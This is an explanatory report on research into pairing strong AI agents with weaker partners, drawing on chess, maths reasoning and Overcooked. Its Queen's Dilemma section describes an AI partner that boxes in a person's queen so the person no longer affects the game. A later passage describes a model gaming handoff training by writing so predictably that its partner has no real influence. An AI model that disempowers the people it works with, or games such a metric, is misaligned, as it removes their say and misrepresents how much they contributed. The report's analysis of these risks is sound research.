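In the worked example, suppose the partner would play A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time without advice, for an expected score of 0.60. Replacing their move with B raises the score by 0.10. Replacing it with A, as Stockfish would advise, lowers the score by 0.24, so the partner does better with no advice than with Stockfish's.

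If the machine may intervene only once, choosing the move with the highest Q is optimal, because the person then makes all the remaining moves on their side, as Q assumes. This requires computing Q from the person's actual policy, which in practice the machine can only estimate.

Timing is harder than choosing the move. After a game, one can find the position where Δ was largest, but during play the machine has to decide whether to use its one intervention now or save it for a better moment. This is an optimal stopping problem. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied games between engines and found that one well-timed strong move raised the weaker engine's average score from about 0.51 to 0.71, while a strong move at a random moment hardly helped.

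With several interventions, Q is no longer exact, because it is calculated as if the person will make all the later moves. The correct value depends on the mixture of the two players, which in turn depends on an intervention rule that has not yet been worked out. Narayanan and colleagues use Q anyway and describe the method as a heuristic. If the budget is small, the game stays close to one the person would have played alone, so the error should be small too.

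### Half a million simulated interventions

To estimate how people play, the researchers further trained a Leela network on 256 million positions from blitz games on Lichess. The players' ratings were spread evenly from 400 to 2800, and the network received the player's rating as an input, so a single model could imitate any level. It outputs the probability of each human move and a forecast of the result, both of which Valuemax needs.

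They then drew 100,000 random positions from games at each of five ratings: 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. In each position they tried the move the human had played, Stockfish's choice and Valuemax's choice. From each resulting position the model played 64 games against itself, with both sides set to the original player's rating.

Valuemax did better than both Stockfish and the human move at all five ratings. Its lead over Stockfish was a little more than two percentage points at rating 800 and about 0.3 at rating 2400. By the Elo formula, two percentage points is worth about a 14-point rating advantage for the whole game. That is a fair amount for one move at a random point in a game, since most moves matter little. The lead shrinks at higher ratings, as the theory predicts, because stronger players play closer to the continuation Stockfish assumes.

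The simulation favours Valuemax because the same network chose the Valuemax moves and played out the games. If the network was wrong about how people handle some kind of position, the simulated games might well have repeated the error.

The assumption about the opponent matters more for partners. Stockfish assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, while Valuemax assumes an opponent with the same rating as the player. A Valuemax move can therefore score well because the player can easily follow it up, or because it sets a trap that a weak opponent won't see through. The simulation doesn't separate these two effects, and only the first concerns a partner's ability to carry on a plan.

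### Why Stockfish's advice wins once interventions are frequent

In a second simulation, the model played whole games from the starting position. The machine intervened whenever the expected gain over the human policy exceeded a threshold, which the researchers varied to change how often it intervened. They ran 2,560 games for each combination of strategy, threshold and rating.

At every rating, Valuemax did better than Stockfish when there were few interventions, and Stockfish did better when there were many. At rating 800, Valuemax stayed ahead even when the machine replaced up to half of the player's moves, but at 2400 it was ahead only up to about 5%, or two moves in a game of 40.

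The table in the worked example shows the same pattern. If the partner finds each reply 60% of the time, A is the right choice only when the engine makes more than two-thirds of the moves, but if the partner finds 87% of them, an occasional engine move is enough. For a partner who finds 80%, Valuemax puts A at 0.58 however often the engine will move later, and Stockfish puts it at 0.95. If the engine makes half of the later moves, A's true value is 0.75. Both estimates are wrong, but Stockfish's leads to the better choice, because B is worth only 0.70.

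Frequent intervention also leads to positions that players of that rating seldom reach. The model learned from human games, so its forecasts there are probably less reliable. At high ratings the benefit is only a few tenths of a point, so even a small forecasting error could cancel it.

The switch from one best recommendation to another is a general feature of advice that people follow only some of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows an algorithm with probability θ and otherwise keeps to old habits:

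π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base.

Here π_alg is what the algorithm recommends, π_base is the person's habit, and π_eff is what actually happens. The best recommendation provably stays the same over a range of θ, then changes abruptly at a breakpoint. In the worked example, θ is the engine's share of the moves and the breakpoint is 68%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that ignoring θ can be harmful. In one example, the algorithm recommends a route with a slightly higher reward, but the route passes through a state where the person habitually makes a bad choice. They compare this to recommending a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. In the settings they plot, the person does worse than with no advice unless the person follows the algorithm more than 95% of the time. With other settings, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

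A machine could in principle evaluate each move based on the actual mix of players who will make the remaining moves, and the agents that Hamade and colleagues trained to play alongside Maia learn to do roughly that. Valuemax and Stockfish sit at the two ends of the range, with Valuemax assuming that the partner makes all the remaining moves and Stockfish assuming that the partner makes none.

Narayanan and colleagues also examined the positions where Valuemax intervenes when it replaces about 5% of moves. At rating 800, these positions differed most clearly from others in that the opponent's king was unusually exposed. They suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack they have built up, while stronger players can manage alone. If so, Valuemax helps largely by finding the decisive move, which leaves the player little to follow up. The analysis is only descriptive, but it is another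 hint that the gains don't all come from choosing easier plans.

### Twenty players and 600 games

For the test with people, the researchers recruited 20 players through local chess clubs: seven with standardised ratings between 800 and 1600, six between 1600 and 2000, and seven between 2000 and 2400. Each played 30 games, ten starting with a human's move, ten with Stockfish's and ten with Valuemax's.

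The players took over after the chosen move had already been made, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move. Their opponent was the human model. Because the players could neither reject the move nor ask about it, the study is a clean test of a handoff, but not of how they would have responded to a recommendation.

Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after Valuemax's move than after either of the others. In the lowest-rated group, Valuemax's move led Stockfish's by more than 35 percentage points. Among players rated between 2000 and 2400, there was no detectable difference between the two.

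These gaps are much larger than the two points in the simulation because the positions were unusual. The researchers chose 20 positions at each of the five ratings where the model predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish's move and the usual human move by at least 20 percentage points. They selected positions this way because detecting the average effect could have taken tens of thousands of games. The 35-point gap is therefore not an estimate of what weaker players would gain from Valuemax in an ordinary game.

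The simulation gives a rough idea of how rare such positions are. The model never forecasts a worse result for Valuemax's move than for Stockfish's, so if the average gap is 0.3 points, as it is at rating 2400, at most about 1.5% of positions can have a gap of 20 points. At 800, the limit is slightly above 10%. Both limits assume that the model's forecasts match the simulated results on average.

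The study does provide good evidence that the mechanism works in people. Positions picked for their extreme predicted gaps usually include some where the prediction is too high, so we would expect the real gap to be smaller than 20 points. In the lowest group it was much larger, apparently because the model had overestimated how well weak players would cope after Stockfish's move.

For the strongest players, the model seems to have made the opposite mistake. It again predicted a gap of at least 20 points, but these players did equally well after either move. The researchers note that strong human play is hard to imitate. One plausible reason is that strong players calculate ahead, while the model chooses its moves without search, so it may have predicted that they would miss replies they could work out.

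The result for strong players is uncertain, however. Seven people played 70 games with each kind of first move, so the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way. An advantage of 20 points is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one of five or ten.

The opponent is a problem in this study too, because the players faced the model whose mistakes Valuemax relied on to choose its move. Some of their wins may therefore have come from traps. Repeating the games against Stockfish would remove that advantage, but weak players would then lose almost every game whatever the first move was. It would be more practical to keep the same players and starting positions and vary the opponent's rating. If Valuemax's lead over Stockfish's move persisted against stronger opponents, it would have to come mainly from positions that the players found easier to handle.

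## What happens when a superhuman engine and a weaker player share one side of the board?

The club players who tested Valuemax took over from the machine once, then played on alone. In many shared tasks control passes back and forth, so the machine also has to handle whatever its partner does in between. Hamade and colleagues built two chess games that work like this and designed three agents to play them beside a weak partner. The agents beat teams led by Leela, with scores of up to 66.5%, although all three lost heavily to Leela at ordinary chess. All the players, including the weak ones, were programs.

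### Two ways to share a side

Each team has a strong player, the *senior*, and a weak one, the *junior*. In the main experiments, both juniors are Maia 1100, one senior is Leela, and the other is the agent under test. The researchers used a small Leela network and a short search, but still estimate this version's rating at about 3050, slightly above the best human players.

In the *stochastic tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it. The partners can't consult each other, so a senior may start a combination and Maia may have to play the next move. Because some sequences of tosses favour one colour, the researchers played each sequence twice, with the teams swapping sides. If a sequence is so lopsided that the same colour wins both times, each team gets one win, which pulls the score towards 50%. The agents' winning margins may therefore understate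 how much the seniors differ.

*Hand and brain* is a variant that grandmasters and amateurs also play. The senior, as the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior, as the hand, decides which knight to move and where. Maia picks randomly among the moves of that piece type, weighted by the probability it gives each one, so the brain can't be sure which move Maia will play. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks moves that suit his partner instead of the best ones.

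The tag team resembles a self-driving car that may have to hand over to its driver at any moment. Hand and brain is more like a program that shortlists shares and leaves the final choice to an investor.

### Three partners for Maia

The *tree agent* combines Maia with the same kind of tree search that Leela uses. Maia's network supplies both the likely moves and the forecasts of the result, with no input from a strong engine. The search gives little weight to lines that only an engine would find, because Maia assigns their moves low probabilities.

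The *expector* looks two half-moves ahead, at the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either could come from a senior or a junior, which makes four equally likely cases. The expector simulates all four for each of its five most promising moves, asks a shallow Leela search for the winning chances w at the end, and plays the move with the highest average:

m* = argmax_m ¼ · [w(m, 00) + w(m, 01) + w(m, 10) + w(m, 11)],

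where 0 stands for a junior's move and 1 for a senior's. This is the value calculation from the previous section, cut off after two half-moves. In hand and brain, the expector instead averages over the moves that Maia is likely to make with each type of piece. The method needs a model of every other player whose moves it simulates, and Hamade and colleagues treat it as a gold standard more than a practical design.

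The *attuned agent* is Leela with extra training. The researchers had two identical teams of Leela and Maia play 10,000 games against each other, then adjusted Leela's network to predict the moves and results. The attuned agent therefore learned to evaluate positions for a team in which Maia makes half the moves, rather than for Leela alone. Eight repetitions of the training gave tag-team scores between 53.5% and 56%, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

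The agent's training data included both Leela's and Maia's moves. The researchers expected Maia's moves to weaken the agent, so they also trained a version on Leela's moves alone. That version was much better at ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% of the points against Leela instead of 12.5%, but its tag-team score dropped from 55% to 52%. The researchers suspect that an agent trained on Maia's moves partly searches the moves Maia might play next, as the tree agent does.

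### The scores

Each figure below is a share of the points over 1,000 to 10,000 games.

| Senior | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55% to 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned agent | 55% | 55% to 56% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The table gives ranges because the paper reports slightly different figures in two places. The expector and the attuned agent have a separate version for each game, and the last column refers to the tag-team versions. The attuned agent trained for hand and brain did worse at ordinary chess, with 4.5%.

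By the Elo formula, the expector is about 120 points stronger than Leela as the senior player on a tag team, but about 315 points weaker when it plays alone. The contrast is even greater for the tree agent, which scored one point in 200 against Leela at ordinary chess but led the winning team in both shared games.

In both games, two Maias lost badly to a team of Leela and Maia (last row of the table). Resemblance to the junior therefore can't be the whole reason a weak senior does well, because then Maia's best partner would be another Maia.

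In hand and brain, Maia playing without a brain scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia, compared with 27.5% when a second Maia acted as its brain. Instructions from a partner with no extra skill apparently make the hand play worse, because they prevent it from choosing moves that were just as sensible.

Leela's team still took a third of the points against the expector's team and at least 40% against the others. The experiment shows that the stronger player can be a measurably worse teammate.

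### Helping a partner and luring an opponent

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues had a separate copy of Leela estimate the winning chances before and after every move. A move's *loss* is how many percentage points it takes off the mover's chances. In the expector's tag-team games, the expector lost 1.37 points per move, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. The expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's Maia partner.

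The gap between the two Maias was widest when their teams were ahead. A single bad move by the junior can lose a winning position but does little further harm in a losing one.

A gap like this can arise if the senior is *helping* its partner by leaving it positions it can handle, or *luring* the opposing junior into positions where it blunders (the paper calls this "tricking"). To separate these effects, the researchers compared Maia's loss after a senior's move with its loss after a junior's move from the same team. The table shows the size of each effect in percentage points.

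| Senior | Luring the opposing Maia | Helping its own Maia, if Leela moved in between | Helping its own Maia, if the other Maia moved in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 1.38 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Tree agent | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Attuned agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Leela, in the same games | −0.27 to −0.01 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

All three agents lured the opposing Maia into mistakes more than Leela did. The expector also gave its partner far more immediate help than Leela did. The attuned agent did not measurably help its partner more than Leela did, but its team still won 55% of the points.

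Some of the attuned agent's advantage built up more slowly. Its Maia lost 0.37 points less than Leela's even when neither senior had made either of the last two moves. The tree agent's advantage in these cases was 0.56 points, while the expector, which never looks further than two half-moves, had none. The researchers then let Leela and the attuned agent choose moves in the same positions. The opposing Maia lost nearly as much after Leela's moves as after the attuned agent's. The losses were 3.87 and 3.95 points in positions reached by Leela's team, and 4.33 and 4.46 in positions reached by the attuned agent's team. Changing the set of positions therefore made a difference of about half a point, several times as much as changing the engine. So the attuned agent appears to win mainly by steering the game towards positions where the other side's weak player makes mistakes.

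Two cut-down versions of the expector give the clearest comparison between luring opponents and helping a partner. The luring version looked only at the opponents' reply, so it could set traps but could not plan for its partner. The helping version assumed that Leela would always reply for the opponents, so a trap for Maia had no value and only its own team's next move counted. The luring version scored 62.5% (an advantage of about 89 Elo points) and the helping version 57% (about 49 points), compared with 66.5% (about 119 points) for the complete agent. Hamade and colleagues suspect that luring is easier because the agent needs to foresee only one move, the one immediately after its own.

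For cooperation, the 57% score is more relevant than the headline figure, because a surgeon or driver who takes over from a machine has no weak opponent for the machine to trick. That score is a real gain, achieved by an agent that looks only two half-moves ahead, but the gain is less than half of the expector's advantage over Leela.

People set the same kind of trap. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs describes young grandmasters who choose lines that engines rate as slightly inferior because their opponents know those lines less well and find them harder to play. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered a standard opening with a move that engines had long marked as flawed, and he won the game.

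### A good brain that hardly helps its hand

In hand and brain, the researchers could measure the brain's help directly by comparing the move Maia made on the brain's instruction with the move Maia would have made without one. The expector's instructions improved its hand's play by 0.3 points per move. The tree agent was the best brain of the three, but the paper reports a figure of −0.22 for it, which would mean that its instructions made its hand play worse.

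That minus sign is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown of the same games implies a net saving. In 16% of cases, the tree agent's instruction led Maia to switch to the move the agent had in mind, which saved 4.3 points on average. In another 14%, Maia had to move a different type of piece and still missed the intended move, which lost 2.1 points. The instruction made no difference in the other cases. The net saving is therefore about 0.4 points per move. The same calculation for Leela gives about 0.7, whereas the paper reports −0.01. By either measure, the tree agent's instructions helped its hand less than Leela's did, but its team still took 60% of the points.

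Luring explains part of this. When the tree agent corrected Maia's choice, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after a correction by Leela. The tree agent's team may also have reached positions that were easier to play. Without instructions, Maia would have lost 3.29 points per move in those positions, compared with 3.75 in the ones Leela's team reached. If so, the agent helped its partner through the positions they reached rather than through its instructions, and a comparison of single moves can't detect that kind of help.

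### When the model of the partner is wrong

In the main experiments, the expector had an exact model of its partner, Maia, because it simulated Maia by running it. No machine will have an exact model of a person, so Hamade and colleagues tested how much worse the agents perform with a partner they were not built for.

They began with a stronger junior, Maia 1900, and built a second set of agents for it. These agents also beat Leela when they played with the weaker junior, Maia 1100, scoring 51% to 57% across both games. The agents built for Maia 1100 often failed when they played with Maia 1900. The tree agent scored 41.5% in the tag team, and the attuned agent scored 37.5% in hand and brain. The researchers guess that agents built for the weaker junior take more risks to set traps, and that these risks backfire when Maia 1900 doesn't fall for the traps.

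The experiment offers only weak guidance on whether a machine should overestimate a partner of unknown skill, because it changed the strength of the juniors without testing the partner and opponent roles separately. If the researchers' guess is right, the harmful mistake was underestimating the opponent rather than the partner.

For the next test, Hamade and colleagues picked 23 Maia models at random, each adapted to one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. Each model played as the expector's junior in the tag team, while the expector still simulated a generic Maia of the nearest rating. The expector's team had a median score of 53.3%. After 3,000 games with each model, it was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23, and the results for the other five were unclear.

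The paper concludes that a generic model is good enough to make an agent compatible with individuals. This is true in the sense that the agent usually beats Leela, but its lead over 50% shrank from 16.5 points to 3.3, a loss of about four-fifths. For two other players, rated 1650 and 1950, the researchers also gave the expector the player's own model. Its score rose from 57% to 68% with one player and from 53% to 66.5% with the other. Knowing the individual therefore seems to help a lot, at least for an agent that plans move by move. The tree agent gained nothing from the personal models and did clearly worse with one of them.

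The hardest test replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish limited to searching 25 positions per move. It plays about as well as Maia 1100 but makes very different mistakes. With this partner, the expector and the attuned agent built for Maia each scored 44%, worse than Leela, which has no model of its partner. After the researchers rebuilt the agents for the new partner, the expector scored 55% and the attuned agent 51%. Partners of similar strength can thus need quite different treatment, and an agent that plans around the wrong partner can do worse than one with no partner model.

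### What the simulated partners leave out

The weak partners in these experiments differ from people in several ways. Maia does not infer its stronger partner's plans, and it plays no better or worse after 50 games with the same partner. A person may work out the purpose of a strange move, or lose confidence because of it. In the Valuemax trial, a model of human play overestimated how well real players would cope in some cases and underestimated it in others.

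Hamade and colleagues say the natural next step is trials with human players. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 club players played hand and brain with Maia as their partner, but the study examined how they chose between the two roles rather than whether a compatible partner helped them more than a strong one.

Another chess study gives some idea of how people play after a machine stops helping them. According to INSEAD Knowledge, researchers sometimes showed players the best move and then left them to continue without help. The players did better on that move, but on the following moves they made more mistakes than usual and took longer to decide. Knowledge at Wharton, in what appears to be an account of the same study, says the researchers wanted to know whether relying on AI has drawbacks even when its advice is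 correct.

The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. They attribute it to the players' state of mind, arguing that players who receive an answer think less and are then unprepared for what comes next. The positions could also be to blame, because even a fully attentive player may struggle to follow up an engine's move. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some players a move that is easy to follow up. If their play declined just as much afterwards, the cause would have to be the interruption to their thinking.

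As a partner, Maia can reproduce only the effect of difficult positions on a player's moves. It uses the same amount of computation for every move, so an agent trained with it never learns that its interventions might make a partner careless.

### Is it enough that a partner can use the output?

On 31 March 2026, *Nature* published a comment, quoted in Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI*, that draws a general lesson from the experiment by Hamade and colleagues. It argues that instead of asking whether a person can understand an AI system's output, "we should check whether they can act on it ...".

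This check, like the follow-up standard in the chess paper, doesn't depend on an explanation. This is an advantage because an explanation can make people feel they understand only until they face the next decision.

The chess experiment compared the effects of compatibility and playing strength, and its evidence on that question is strong. But it doesn't show that usable output matters more than understood output, because it never compared those. Maia has no understanding to measure, and no version of the experiment gave the junior an explanation.

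The comment also describes the winning agents as making moves that their partners could build on. This fits the expector and, to some extent, the tree agent. It doesn't fit the attuned agent, whose partner got no measurable immediate help, or the luring version of the expector, which ignored its partner's next move and still scored 62.5%. A team's success therefore doesn't prove that the weaker member could use the stronger one's moves. An experimenter has to examine the weaker member's own moves to establish that.

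"Productively" is also harder to define outside chess, a difficulty the comment partly anticipates. The rules of chess determine who has won, but the comment notes that professionals in health care, law and education keep adjusting their practices, and that a field needs to retain its capacity to innovate. A junior lawyer might receive half a contract from an AI system and complete it without trouble, yet the contract may still protect the client against the wrong risk. She can discover this only if she knows what the existing clauses are for, and she would get full marks either way on a test that counts completed contracts.

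Usability, meaning whether the person can continue the system's plan, seems the right thing to test when the person may suddenly have to take control and the result is easy to judge, as with a car on a motorway. It is not enough when the person is also supposed to notice that the plan has the wrong aim.

### The Queen's Dilemma

A machine that can predict its partner's mistakes can use those predictions to make the partner's task easier or to ensure that the partner's choices no longer matter. The thought experiment *Queen's Dilemma* illustrates this with another shared game of chess.

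One AI plays White, and a person and a second AI share Black. Before each of Black's moves, the person rolls a die, and on a six may move the queen or pass. The AI partner makes all the other moves and may use any piece, including the queen. The person wants to win and tells the partner to put winning first. The partner might then arrange Black's other pieces so that the queen can't move. The person would still have every right the rules gave them, but could no longer affect the game.

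A rough calculation shows when boxing in the queen would help the team. Suppose Black has 30 moves left, so the person can expect about five turns. If each turn lowers the team's winning probability by four percentage points, roughly as much as Maia's moves do in the tag team, the person will lower it by 20 points in total. If boxing in the queen reduces the loss to one point per turn, it saves 15 points. The partner should do it whenever playing with a trapped queen loses fewer than 15 points elsewhere.

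In real chess, boxing in the queen would often hurt the team more than that, because the queen is the strongest piece and White's queen stays free. But a partner strong enough to beat White without much help from its own queen could still win, so the incentive to box it in grows with the gap in skill. The incentive also depends on the person's judgement. Someone who passes whenever they see no clear improvement does little damage, so the partner has hardly anything to gain from boxing the queen in.

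The scoring in Hamade and colleagues' two games would not penalise a senior engine for leaving its junior partner little to decide, because the senior earns points when the team wins despite the junior's moves. A position with five good moves is safe to hand to a weak partner, but so is one with only one legal move. In hand and brain, the brain can force a move openly by naming the king when the king has only one square to go to. The tree agent did not win chiefly in this way, since Maia would have picked the same move unprompted 60% of the time. But a high skill-compatibility score doesn't measure how much the weaker partner decided.

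One reply to the dilemma is that the person gave the wrong instruction. Someone who only wanted to win would not mind a trapped queen, and could simply pass on every turn. A person who does mind wants something besides the win, namely a say in how the game goes. A machine that truly pursued this person's goals would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning in exchange for leaving the queen free. On this view the conflict comes from leaving half of what the person wants out of the objective, and it disappears once the objective is complete:

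U = V(s, π) + β · E(s),

where V is the expected result as before, E(s) measures the person's influence in position s, and β is the weight the person gives to it.

The reply seems right, but both new terms are hard to define. One candidate for E is *empowerment*, a measure from information theory of how strongly a person's choice of action determines what happens next. If each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares. With the option to pass, the person has 28 choices, or about 4.8 bits of empowerment. If the queen is boxed in, the person can only pass and has 0 bits.

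This measure counts a move that loses the queen the same as one that wins the game, so a machine that maximised it might leave its partner with 20 possible moves that are all blunders. If only moves above some standard counted, the machine would decide which of the person's options are worth having, and the person may disagree. As for β, people rarely know how many lost games they would accept for a greater say, and the acceptable trade-off surely differs between a friendly game and a medical operation.

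If the machine's goals differ from the person's, the two can also bargain. The person can threaten to play bad queen moves on purpose unless the machine leaves the queen some freedom. The machine must then either let the person keep some influence or remove all of it, which means playing without a queen. The threat works only while the person's turns can still do damage, so it weakens as the machine improves.

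### Training a model for what its partner can do

Unlike chess, many tasks have no opponent to lure. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applies the tag-team setup to written reasoning. The strong partner is a language model that learns by trial and error to solve problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions. While it writes a solution, a weaker model takes over at random points and writes some of the words. The weaker model doesn't change during training.

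The strong model is rewarded only if the finished solution is right, so it must write reasoning that the weaker model can continue. West and colleagues call this *handoff robustness* and define intelligible reasoning by it. In their tests the strong model gave up jargon and adapted its wording to its partner, and its accuracy stayed high. A maths problem has no weak opponent to lure into mistakes, so luring can't explain any of this improvement. In that respect the result is clearer evidence that the strong model helps its partner than the chess scores are, although the partner is again a program.

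*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. It measures how well the strong model works alone and, separately, how well its solutions still work after a handoff and how easily the weaker model can follow them. The paper notes that several other groups have found that strong reasoning does not automatically produce text that helps a weaker model, so it is useful to measure these separately.

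Tandem training makes it more likely that a partner can finish the task, but it may not give the partner more influence. A strong model could pass the test by writing so predictably that any partner would add the same next words, the written equivalent of a boxed-in queen. Experimenters could check for this by giving the weaker model a new fact halfway through, such as a corrected price in a shopping problem. If the partner has real influence, the final answer should reflect the new fact rather than revert to the original once the strong model regains control.

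Influence can also mean more than having effective options. A player can have a completely free queen and still only repeat the engine's suggestions, which a count of legal moves would not reveal. The AI company Anthropic has analysed conversations with its assistant for signs of *disempowerment*, meaning that users become less able to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act in line with their values. It considers AI's influence helpful in the vast majority of cases.

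A handoff score also doesn't measure what the partner can do after the machine has gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help. But after about ten minutes of help, those who lost access did worse than people who had never used the AI, and they gave up more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants came to expect immediate answers and so missed out on the experience of working through difficulties.

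The trials measured behaviour shortly after the help ended, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. They do show that a human partner changes during the collaboration, which neither Maia nor the weaker language model in tandem training can do. Training beside a fixed partner doesn't reward an agent for preserving the partner's skill. To reward this, a developer could add a training stage in which the partner solves new problems alone and the agent's reward depends on the result. That partner would have to be a person, or a model that learns and forgets as people do.

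## What happens when each partner predicts the other wrongly?

The expector could run Maia to predict its partner, but a person and a machine that work together have to predict each other from experience. The machine's experience often consists of games with other machines, while the person may have spent only a few hours with an earlier version of the machine.

### How self-play produces private conventions

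Self-play suits competitive games partly because an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the machine plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the machine gets 7. In the cooperative game, the machine chooses the branch where good play by both would earn 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the lowest score in the game.

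In cooperative games, self-play also creates habits that no outsider could guess. For example, two cooks meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to their own left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. If the partner steps left with probability p, stepping left is worth p and stepping right is worth 1 − p. Two copies of an untrained agent start near p = 0.5. Random variation might soon move p to 0.52, making left worth 0.52 and right 0.48, so training makes left more likely. The gap widens until the copies step left every time and score 1. Another run of the same program could just as easily have settled on right.

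An agent that always steps right or always steps left scores perfectly with the partner it trained with, but can fail with a new one. Agents from two separate training runs choose the same side half the time, so they score 0.5 on average. A person who steps right 90% of the time scores 0.9 with the right-stepping agent and 0.1 with the left-stepping one. Both agents have perfect training scores, so those scores can't be used to predict this difference. An agent trained on a record of this person's steps would always go right and score 0.9.

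The card game Hanabi leaves far more room for such private conventions. Two players try to stack cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand at once. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents paired with partners from separate training runs scored barely more than zero.

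*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposes to remedy this by shuffling the labels of interchangeable options during training, so that the partners can't build a habit on them. In its example, two players must pull the same lever out of ten. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine at random, so two agents trained separately match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. With shuffled labels, the agent can't tell the nine apart, so it learns to pull the tenth. Shuffling doesn't help in the corridor, where neither side stands out and the agent has to know which side people use.

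Published Hanabi scores show how much the method achieved. Different researchers measured them under different conditions, so small differences mean little.

| Learning agent | With a copy of itself | With agents it did not train with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

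All three agents score almost perfectly when paired with copies of themselves. The middle agent also does well with unfamiliar programs but loses more than half of its points with people, so doing well with unfamiliar programs is a poor guide to doing well with people. Other-Play's score of 15.8 is close to the average of 17 that *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports for pairs of people on a Hanabi site.

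### Overcooked

To see whether a model of human play would help, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, as many times as they can. The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, with roughly 16 usable games per kitchen, and split the recordings in half. They trained an imitation model on each half, then used one model as the training partner for a new agent and the other as a stand-in for a human during tests.

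In simulation, agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated human partner. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained alongside a model of human behavior did much better.

Sixty people recruited online then each played with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model beat both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. The self-play agents failed in ways that resemble the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they walked only clockwise or only anticlockwise and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the human was filling the bottom one.

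The agent trained with the human model had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the agents' habits and adapted, for example by staying out of a corner that an agent always crossed with its soup. This would help the strangest agents most, because people had more to adapt to. The agent trained with the human model could not exploit such learning, because the model imitated people but did not learn during a game.

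This approach works less well when the human model is poor. In two of the kitchens, the imitation model predicted people badly, and the agent trained with it performed worse. A separate agent, which planned its moves by expecting its partner to act like the imitation model, got stuck in loops when it was paired with the slightly different stand-in for a human.

### Variety instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later methods make it more plausible. One of them, *fictitious co-play*, uses no human data. It trains self-play agents from different random starting points, also saves some partly trained versions of them, and then trains a single agent to do well with all of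 these partners.

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), 400 people each played a simple grid game with one of five agents. Fictitious co-play clearly beat self-play and did not differ significantly from an agent trained with a model of human behaviour. A related method that makes the training partners more varied did about as well as fictitious co-play. Training with varied partners thus seems to give much of the benefit of human data, at least in a small game.

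An agent's training partners don't cover everything a person might do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignores this and adds onions to the pot, which makes a mixed soup that doesn't match any order. Presumably none of its training partners had a preference like this, since they all played only for points.

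Good results on such tests also need careful interpretation. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on conventions chosen to differ from one another, and tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the paper's own agent beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and participants might score higher with a partner they know than with an expert they have never met.

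### A more accurate machine and a worse team

The people who learned to avoid the Overcooked agent's favourite corner had formed a mental model of their partner. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens to such a model when the partner changes. In its setting, a person decides whether to follow each of an AI system's recommendations, so the most useful thing for them to know is the system's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

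One example is a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients and no longer checks those predictions. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

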